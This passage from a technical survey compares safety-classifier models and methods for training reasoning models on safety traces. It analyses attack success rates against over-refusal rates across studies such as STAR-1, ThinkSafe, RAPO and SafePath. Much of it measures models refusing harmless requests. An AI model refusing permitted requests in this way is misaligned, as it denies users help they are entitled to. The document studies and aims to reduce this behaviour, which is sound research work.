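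Na also resampled the reasoning guard's traces and took a majority vote, which changed the final verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe of the model's hidden states put its confidence that content was harmful at about 0.67 both early in the trace and at the verdict. This resembles the early fixing of verdicts in chat models, and one might expect it from training on explanations of known labels. Resampling alone is weaker evidence that the verdict is fixed early, since a guard that worked out the right answer in its trace would also reach the same verdict each time.

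Many developers can tolerate very few false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless content, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's confidence scores, which are nearly always close to 0 or 1 and so barely separate doubtful cases from clear ones. Na also presents LeanGuard as robust to mislabelled training data because it still scored 80.56% with 30% of its labels corrupted, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted data for comparison.

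None of these tests used an unseen policy. LeanGuard has three fixed outputs and cannot take a policy as input, so changing the rules would require new labels and retraining. Na's conclusion covers standard benchmarks, and the paper predicts that reasoning should help with policies that take several steps to apply.

The two studies' results on standard benchmarks are close. Reasoning added 0.9 points in one and subtracted 0.07 in the other, with different base models, teachers and training methods. Only Sreedhar and colleagues tested unfamiliar policies, where reasoning helped one of their two models. The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the difference between the studies. A small encoder can learn from labels to decide whether a message is harmful in the ordinary sense, but it can't learn that way to decide whether a message breaks a rule the guard has never seen.

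### Two released classifiers

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both are gpt-oss reasoning models that OpenAI trained further to label content under a policy given in the prompt. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) supplies several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all of them.

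| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

These scores look low because errors accumulate across policies. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time, close to the larger safeguard model's score. The original gpt-oss-120b's score would correspond to about 80% accuracy per policy.

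The original models also reason, so the gain of 11 to 14 points comes from the extra training. This is good evidence that models can learn to apply policies better, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the policies in the test were new to the models. It also doesn't say who wrote the reasoning the models trained on, so they may not be distilled students in the sense used here.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, that the models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives, and that their reasoning traces may misstate the policy they are supposed to interpret. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle content, for developers who have few labelled examples,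 and for cases where a quick verdict matters less than a good explanation.

NVIDIA's guard is much smaller, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on one-sentence reasons that the company condensed from longer traces. Qwen3-32B wrote most or all of the longer traces to explain labels it already had. Users can switch the reasoning on or off. Turning it on lowers F1 from 0.848 to 0.842 on standard benchmarks but raises it from 0.857 to 0.868 on unfamiliar policies. This matches the pattern in the research study, but the gain is only about one point, perhaps because the reasons are so short. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a successor that combines custom policies with moderation of images and other languages.

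In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), a team in Qatar, tested both companies' guards on four policies that neither company had written: content for children under 13, respect for vegan diets, cultural norms, and limits on medical advice. They had three people rate between 400 and 1,300 conversations under each policy. Each cell in the table gives F1 with reasoning off, then on.

| Guard | Under 13 | Vegan | Cultural | Medical |
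|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| DynaGuard, 4B | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| NVIDIA's guard, 4B | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.44 | 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.73 |

Reasoning made a large difference only for NVIDIA's guard, which hardly recognized violations of three of the policies without it. Even with reasoning, the guard did worse than the other models, so NVIDIA's own average of 0.868 is a poor guide to how it handles policies far from ordinary safety topics. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the average time per query was almost the same in both settings, so turning reasoning "off" may not have removed much of it.

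Fatehkia and colleagues use language models to turn each policy into scored training examples, then train their own 2-billion-parameter filter on them, so the filter doesn't read the policy itself. It scored 0.88 on the vegan policy and 0.54 on the cultural one, better than any of the guards in the table, and about the same or slightly worse on the other two. For a policy that rarely changes, training it into the weights seems at least as good as having a model read it each time, and far faster.

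### Reasoning only about the hard policies

If reasoning helps only with some policies, a guard could save time by skipping it for the rest. AdaGuard, from the bank Capital One, takes a message and a list of policies and gives a verdict on each policy. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, trained two models of about 4 billion parameters to work in three modes: no reasoning, reasoning about every policy, and an automatic mode that reasons only about policies the model first predicts are hard to apply.

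Supervised fine-tuning on example traces didn't teach the models when to reason. In automatic mode, the fine-tuned Gemma student reasoned on 0.4% of policies and the Nemotron student on none. Only around 14% of the policies in the training data were meant to be hard, so a student could match most of the labels by predicting "easy" every time. Reinforcement learning raised the rates to 32% and 36%, respectively.

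The reward compares two verdicts. Whenever the model reasons about a policy in automatic mode, the researchers also get a verdict from it without reasoning. The basic rewards are then:

- 1.5 if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict
- 1.0 if both verdicts were right and the policy was hard, or 0.8 if it was easy
- −0.75 if both were wrong
- −1.25 if reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one

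Without this comparison, the model soon reasoned about nearly everything. The comparison also directly measures the effect of reasoning. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the Gemma student's verdicts on policies it chose to reason about, and made about 17% wrong that had been right. For the Nemotron student, reasoning corrected 20% and made 18% wrong. Unlike the traces Na resampled, these often changed the verdict, but the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

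The researchers kept 20 categories of content out of training and tested the Gemma student on policies written for them.

| Mode | F1, held-out policies | F1, standard benchmarks | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 86.6% | 89.8% | 116 |
| Reasoning about everything | 88.2% | 90.0% | 1,069 |
| Automatic | 88.2% | 90.8% | 669 |

The automatic mode kept the full 1.6-point gain on held-out policies with about a third fewer tokens. The gain was small because most policies were easy. On the hard ones, reasoning raised F1 by seven to nine points for Gemma before reinforcement learning, and from 21.8% to 44.9% for the fully trained Nemotron student. But longer reasoning isn't always better. On the same held-out policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.7% at its low reasoning setting and 77.7% at its high one.

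The held-out policies are a weaker test than the name suggests. The researchers acknowledge that they generated them from public safety datasets by the same process as the training policies. WildGuard, an older guard with a fixed definition of harm, scored 77.5% on them. Most of the violations must therefore have been harmful in the ordinary sense, and a guard could recognize many of them without using the policy. Violations of policies like the stockbroker's, which forbid something innocent, would be much harder to recognize that way.

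### Compressing the reasoning

Li and colleagues built LPG after their tests with deleted and reordered rules. It reasons without writing the reasoning out. A teacher model, Qwen3-32B, receives the correct verdict and the number of any broken rule, then explains the user's intent and how the relevant rules apply. The 4-billion-parameter student replaces this explanation with ten latent tokens, four for intent and six for policy. At each latent token, the student feeds a transformed version of its hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It then writes only the verdict and the number of any broken rule.

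During training, the student has to match the teacher's hidden states at the start of the verdict and reconstruct a short summary of the teacher's reasoning from its latent tokens. Matching the hidden states matters most, since accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 20 points without it. Li and colleagues also varied the policy lists across training examples so that the student couldn't rely on a rule's position or exact wording.

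They tested LPG on a version of the DynaBench benchmark in which cases average about 14 rules and have as many as 91. They shuffled the rules and added copies of cases with the violated rule deleted. A student trained on the same data without reasoning was 68.1% accurate. Ten latent tokens raised accuracy to 72.2%. Written reasoning raised it to about 73.1%, but with nearly five times the delay. The experiment is much like Na's, except that the guard has to read the rules, and reasoning does help.

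GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model reached only 57.7% accuracy on this test. It had trained on more than 127,000 explanations, but those explained ordinary harm labels and weren't based on a changing set of rules. Learning to write reasons evidently doesn't teach a guard model to apply a policy it is given.

LPG's advantage over other policy-reading guards is less clear. It beat DynaGuard-8B by 15 points on GuardSet-X, but LPG had trained on other examples from that dataset. On the altered DynaBench, its lead was only 0.4 points, though LPG is half the size. On PolicyGuardBench, a set of web-agent tasks that LPG hadn't trained on, its F1 was 77.9%, against 77.0% for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard and 77.6% for GuardReasoner. Li and colleagues' student models were wrong on more than a quarter of the cases in the altered DynaBench, with or without written reasoning.

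## How over-refusal changes after training on safety traces

As the example of Models A and B showed, a lower ASR can come from better judgment or just a lower threshold for refusing. The ORR helps tell these apart because lowering the threshold raises it, while improving judgment doesn't necessarily do so. With a few simplifying assumptions, the two rates can be used together to estimate how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

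Suppose a model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless prompts form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of harmful prompts form one of the same width centred on $d$, measured in standard deviations. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Phi(t-d), \qquad \mathrm{ORR} = 1-\Phi(t).$$

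| | Separation $d$ | Threshold $t$ | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| More cautious model | 2 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Better judge | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Because the better judge separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly, it matches the more cautious model's ASR at the original threshold without refusing more harmless requests than the original model. Lowering its threshold slightly, to 1.4, would reduce its ASR further and keep its ORR near 8%. Raising the threshold slightly from its original value would put both of its error rates below the original model's.

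A better judge doesn't always improve on both rates, though. If its threshold also fell to 0.5, its ASR would be 0.6% and its ORR 30.9%, which looks like pure caution next to the original model. So when training lowers one rate and raises the other, it helps to estimate the separation, which follows from the two formulas:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{ORR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ASR}).$$

A $d$ of 0 means the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. Real scores won't form perfect bell curves, so small differences in $d$ don't mean much.

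### Six kinds of safety training on hard prompts

The Princeton study *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* measured both rates for four models before and after six kinds of safety training. Its 2,500 harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak and from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written adversarial prompts about subjects such as terrorism and weapons. Its 2,885 harmless prompts came from the over-refusal benchmarks OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot.

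The table includes one training method not described earlier, RAPO. It trains a model on safety traces, then uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. Each cell gives the ASR, then the ORR.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
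| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, every method raised the over-refusal rate, from 21.2% to between 27.7% and 49.9%. RAPO lowered the model's attack success rate from 70.6% to 17.7%, but R1-ACT raised it.

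As noted earlier, no method lowered both rates on any model. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly moves models along the trade-off between them. For some of the methods this seems too harsh. Applying the formula for $d$ to the rates above gives these separations:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| STAR-1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
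| SafeKey | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| R1-ACT | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| ThinkSafe | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RAPO | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| STAIR | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

SafeKey changed Qwen3-8B's refusals almost exactly as lowering its refusal threshold would, and STAR-1 did slightly worse than that. After STAIR, Qwen3-8B refused 46.2% of harmful prompts and 45.3% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a prompt was harmful. ThinkSafe increased the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in all three models, though the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is small enough to be noise. RAPO produced the largest increase of any method in Qwen3-8B and raised the separation from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo.

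Some of these gains may come from training on prompts similar to those in the test. ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, which drew them from WildJailbreak, and RAPO trains on 300 WildJailbreak prompts. Four fifths of the harmful test prompts also come from WildJailbreak, though from its separate evaluation split.

All the separations are small, including those of the untrained models, partly because the researchers deliberately chose harmful prompts worded to look innocent and harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. A model that relied on alarming words would do badly on both.

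### Why STAR-1 made one model refuse less

GPT-OSS-20B refused far less after training on STAR-1, even though the dataset consists almost entirely of refusals. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, and its over-refusal rate (ORR) fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. SafeKey, which builds on STAR-1's data, had nearly the same effect.

Unlike the R1-distilled students, GPT-OSS-20B already had OpenAI's safety training. One possible explanation is that learning to reason in another model's style disrupted the safety reasoning it learned from OpenAI, and that STAR-1's traces were too few to replace it. ThinkSafe's traces, which GPT-OSS-20B wrote itself, did not cause this damage. This fits the latent-knowledge view's warning about outside teachers, although here the loss is in safety rather than mathematics.

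The Princeton version of STAR-1 may also be weaker than the original. Wang and colleagues made 40 updates to the student's weights, using batches of 128 examples. The Princeton researchers used batches of 256 to 640, which allows no more than about 20 updates over the same five passes through the data. They also describe the data as prompts from one dataset with rationales in the style of GPT-4, which doesn't match the original. That mismatch may only be a mistake in the description, but the results for STAR-1 still warrant some caution.

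### Why ThinkSafe looks so different on XSTest

According to *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-8B refused three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (1.2%) after ThinkSafe training. The Princeton researchers report an over-refusal rate of 44.6% for the same model and method, but the two studies used different prompts, graders and training settings.

The prompts probably matter most. The Princeton researchers left XSTest out of their main test, but they did run the untrained models on it:

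| Harmless prompts refused, before training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.1% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| CoCoNot | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| FalseReject | 7.9% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.4% | 23.8% | 45.8% | 58.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B refuses fairly few XSTest prompts but more than half of those in OR-Bench-Hard, and a ThinkSafe student could easily show a similar pattern. XSTest also leaves little room to measure improvement in a model like Qwen3-8B, which refused almost none of the prompts before training.

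Differences in grading seem to explain little of the gap in over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* used one guard model, WildGuard, to detect refusals on XSTest. The Princeton researchers averaged the verdicts of four guard models, including WildGuard. For Qwen3-8B before safety training, the two methods gave over-refusal rates of 0.4% and 1.1%. They might disagree more about a trained model if it often gives partial or heavily qualified answers.

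The graders make a much larger difference on harmful prompts. On WildJailbreak, *ThinkSafe* reports that the untrained Qwen3-8B responds harmfully 38.4% of the time, while the Princeton study reports an ASR of 85.7%. On StrongREJECT, the figures are 4.5% and 30.1%. *ThinkSafe* uses Llama Guard to judge whether a response is harmful, but the Princeton study counts every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a student answers a disguised request with a harmless story or general safety advice, *ThinkSafe* counts that as safe and the Princeton study counts it as a failure. Learning to help with the harmless part of a request therefore wouldn't lower a student's Princeton ASR, although good judgment should produce some responses of this kind.

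The training settings also differed. Both studies used LoRA with the same rank and learning rate, but *ThinkSafe* applied it to two kinds of weight matrices in each attention layer and trained for three passes. The Princeton researchers applied it to all the linear layers of Qwen3-8B, trained for one pass, and added a loss term that keeps the student close to its original predictions. They also filtered the training data with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard, but that can't be the main cause. When *ThinkSafe* made the same substitution, Qwen3-8B's refusals on XSTest rose only from 1.2% to 3.2%.

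Training settings can certainly have effects of this size. In *ThinkSafe*, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled student refused 2.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts after light LoRA training on STAR-1. Two other studies, described earlier, found that STAR-1 versions of the same student refused 34% and 36.4%. Because the student, dataset and benchmark are the same, a low refusal rate on XSTest in *ThinkSafe* may partly mean that the training changed the model little. That student's modest safety gain, also described earlier, is consistent with this.

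The methods also rank differently in the two studies. In *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-8B refused harmless XSTest prompts most often after training with SafeKey (8.8%), followed by STAR-1 and then ThinkSafe. In the Princeton study, SafeKey had the lowest ORR of the three, and ThinkSafe was about level with STAR-1. Harder prompts would raise all three rates but wouldn't necessarily change their order. The ThinkSafe models are public, so researchers could run them on OR-Bench-Hard to see how much of the discrepancy comes from the prompts alone.

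### Adding harmless requests to STAR-1

One remedy is to train the student on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues tried this because their students refused too many harmless requests on XSTest. GPT-4o rewrote each of STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure, and R1 wrote a trace and answer for each. GPT-4o then graded each result from 1 to 5 on safety, on the quality of the reasoning and on how fully the answer helped. The researchers kept the 915 that scored 5 on all three.

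They added 100, 500 or all 915 of these to the original data and trained two R1-distilled students, apparently the ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With all 915, the average rate of correct compliance on XSTest rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

The compliance rate gives half credit for partial refusals:

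$$\frac{N_{\text{full compliance}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial refusal}}}{N_{\text{all}}}.$$

If a student fully answered 70 of 100 prompts, partly refused 16 and fully refused 14, it would score 78%. The 9.2-point gain could therefore come from students answering prompts they used to refuse, or from turning many full refusals into partial ones.

It could also come entirely from a change of threshold. Using 100% minus the compliance rate as the ORR, the separation was 2.05 before the harmless examples and 2.07 after them. The students became less cautious, but they seem to have become no better at distinguishing the two kinds of request. This is some evidence against the judgment view, because the pairs should be ideal for teaching that distinction. Each pair shows two similar requests with different verdicts and traces that explain them. The measurement is rough, though, because the harmful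 and harmless prompts came from different benchmarks.

The Princeton results for SafeKey are consistent with this. Its training set there had 1,915 examples, the sum of STAR-1's 1,000 and the 915 harmless ones, so it probably includes both. On Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeKey's ORR was lower than STAR-1's by 17.5 and 11.8 points, and its ASR was higher by 15.3 and 16.9 points. SafeKey also adds its own training objectives, so the harmless examples may not account for the whole difference.

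### Harmless requests from the same benchmark

The Tsinghua and Huawei study found a much larger benefit from far fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled student on their better kinds of safety trace, with and without 100 harmless prompts. Adding the prompts lowered the highest ORR from 54.7% to 12.0%, but raised the ASR from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

This looks like more than a change of threshold, because the separation would be about 2 at an ORR of 54.7%, and it was at least 2.6 with the harmless prompts. But the 100 training prompts and the 150 test prompts together make up all of XSTest's harmless prompts. XSTest has ten types of prompt, such as questions that use "kill" in a technical sense. A student that had seen several examples of each type could learn to recognize the type without learning anything more general about harm. STAR-1's harmless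 examples came from outside XSTest and helped much less, even though there were nine times as many.

Prompt format may also have given the students a clue about when to refuse. All of the study's harmful training requests were inside jailbreak templates, and the XSTest prompts were not. A student could avoid over-refusal by refusing only prompts that looked like jailbreaks, but it would need some other ability to refuse the plain harmful questions in the test. Testing the students on harmless questions in the same templates would show how much they relied on format.

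Even with harmless examples in the training data, a student can still refuse the wrong prompts. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on refusals without traces got no safer, but its ORR rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on short traces resisted nearly all the attacks, and its ORR rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%, a difference of one prompt.

R1's default traces were the least effective in the study, but they lowered both rates for two students. The over-refusal rate fell from 2.6% to 1.3% for the Llama student and from 2.0% to 0.7% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Each drop amounts to two prompts, so the safer conclusion is that over-refusal didn't increase.

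The choice of teacher also affects over-refusal. When the teacher was instructed to refuse without considering alternatives, the 7-billion-parameter student's ORR was 6.7% with traces from R1 and 13.3% with traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The student trained on Gemini's traces also had the higher ASR, so it was worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more cautious.

FalseReject, one of the Princeton test sets, also offers training data for this purpose. The full collection has about 16,000 harmless queries that look toxic, with structured responses that reason explicitly about why the context makes each request acceptable. FalseReject reports that fine-tuning on this data substantially reduces unnecessary refusals without compromising safety. For the reason XSTest illustrates, the results on other benchmarks are the ones that matter.

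### Reflecting before refusing

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may not be necessary if the student learns to describe a request before refusing it. *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested five safety-trained chat models, comparing a plain instruction to be helpful and safe with one that also told the model to explain the request step by step before answering. The longer instruction raised every model's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts, such as from 84% to 94% for Llama-2-7B. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% or less.

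They then added the reflection to the training data. The students were 15 pretrained models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, that had not yet had safety training. Each student trained on 1,800 ordinary requests with direct answers and 200 harmful requests with refusals. In one version, the refusals stood alone. In another, each refusal followed a short reflection that the student itself had written, guided by five worked examples. In the third, GPT-4 wrote the reflections. None of the versions included harmless requests chosen because they look harmful.

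The table averages the 15 models. The MaliciousInstruction column covers a second set of plainly harmful requests.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest harmless refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | XSTest harmful answered | MaliciousInstruction answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 26.1% | 49.5% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Student's own reflection | 15.3% | 39.5% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4's reflection | 9.3% | 34.9% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

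Both kinds of reflection reduced false refusals in all 15 models, on both benchmarks. Llama-2-70B improved the most, from answering 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts to 96%. With GPT-4's reflections, the average separation between harmful and harmless prompts on XSTest rose from about 2.5 to 3.0, so a higher threshold for refusing can't explain the result. General ability hardly changed.

This is good evidence for the judgment view, since the requests and verdicts were the same in every version. It also agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that students refused fewer harmless prompts when trained on explanations of the danger without a stock refusal. In both studies, the best responses began with something specific to the request. A student that has to start by stating what the user wants may identify a question about killing a Python process as harmless instead of opening with an apology.

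The result partly supports the latent-knowledge view. The students' own reflections produced nearly two thirds of the improvement on XSTest that GPT-4's did, although they also led to slightly more harmful answers. GPT-4's advantage may not come from knowing more about harm, because the two sets of reflections came from different instructions. The students saw examples that restated what a request asks for, whereas GPT-4 saw one that raised a concern about safety and legality.

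Si and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, but this holds only in some model families. With GPT-4's reflections, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both answered 92% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while their 70-billion-parameter versions answered 88% and 86%. The researchers also argue that reflection makes models less dependent on single alarming words, because replacing a word like "kill" with "love" had less effect on refusal with reflection. They tested this on five prompts, including one about how to plan an assassination, where the alarming word is a good reason to refuse.

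STAR-1's traces contain long reflections, but training on them still led to a lot of over-refusal, so reflection alone can't be enough to prevent it. The mix of data is one likely reason, since nine tenths of Si and colleagues' examples were ordinary requests with helpful answers and STAR-1 has none. Si and colleagues also used no jailbreaks in their harmful tests, so it isn't clear that a brief reflection would protect a model against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

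### Reminders while the model is reasoning

Some methods interrupt the model's reasoning without changing its weights. The Princeton researchers tested three of these methods on the same prompts as the trained models.

- SafePath, in its version without training, simply inserts its usual opening sentence about safety into every trace.
- PSR stops after every 32 tokens and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. If the model says yes, PSR discards those tokens and tries again, up to four times.
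- SafeRemind watches how uncertain the model is about its next token. When the uncertainty suddenly drops, which may be a sign that the model is settling on something, it inserts a sentence asking whether the request could involve harmful content.

SafePath and SafeRemind push the model to consider safety even when the request is harmless. In Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath, SafeRemind and PSR lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.3% to about 32% or 33%, but raised the over-refusal rate (ORR) from 38.5% to between 70% and 72%. The model then refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. In Qwen3-8B, PSR barely changed either rate, while SafePath lowered the ASR from 86.9% to 68.2% and raised the ORR from 6.0% to 13.5%.

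Olmo responded better. Its ASR fell from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, and its ORR rose from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%. Over-refusal was high, but the separation roughly doubled, from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.58. So the same reminder can help one model apply its existing knowledge and make another refuse almost indiscriminately. A developer couldn't predict from the ASR which effect the reminder would have, because the ASR fell in both models.

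### Rewarding helpfulness and safety together

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize a student for refusing a harmless request unless the training data contains similar ones. Reinforcement learning can penalize such refusals because a judge scores responses that the student writes itself. RAPO is the clearest example in the Princeton study. It first trains the student on 800 prompts, half of them from STAR-1's harmless set, with a passage of safety reasoning at the start of each trace. In the second stage, the student writes four responses to each prompt, and a language model judge scores whether the safety reasoning suits the level of risk and whether the response is appropriate. Half of these prompts are harmful and half are harmless, so a student that refuses everything should score badly on the harmless half.

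For Qwen3-8B, RAPO gave the best separation of the six methods, with an ASR of 34.7% and an ORR of 35.0%, though that ORR is nearly six times what it was before training. For Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO made both rates worse, and both models then refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. RAPO was designed around Qwen3's trace format, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes several changes needed to run it on the other two models. The failures may be due more to those changes than to competing rewards.

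TARS, a 2025 method from Kim, Tajwar, Raghunathan and Kumar, uses reinforcement learning in a similar way. After light fine-tuning, the student is rewarded for both safety and task completion on a mix of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. The ambiguous prompts are meant to keep it from learning shortcuts such as refusing anything that looks suspicious. Kim et al. report that TARS achieves a better balance between safety and refusal, and that the students reason more about ambiguous requests than clear ones.

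AdvChain keeps supervised fine-tuning but changes the traces. Some begin to comply with a harmful request and then correct course, much as in STAR-S. Others raise unnecessary concerns about a harmless request, then correct the mistake and help. Training only on finished, confident refusals gives the student model no examples of a concern turning out to be unfounded.
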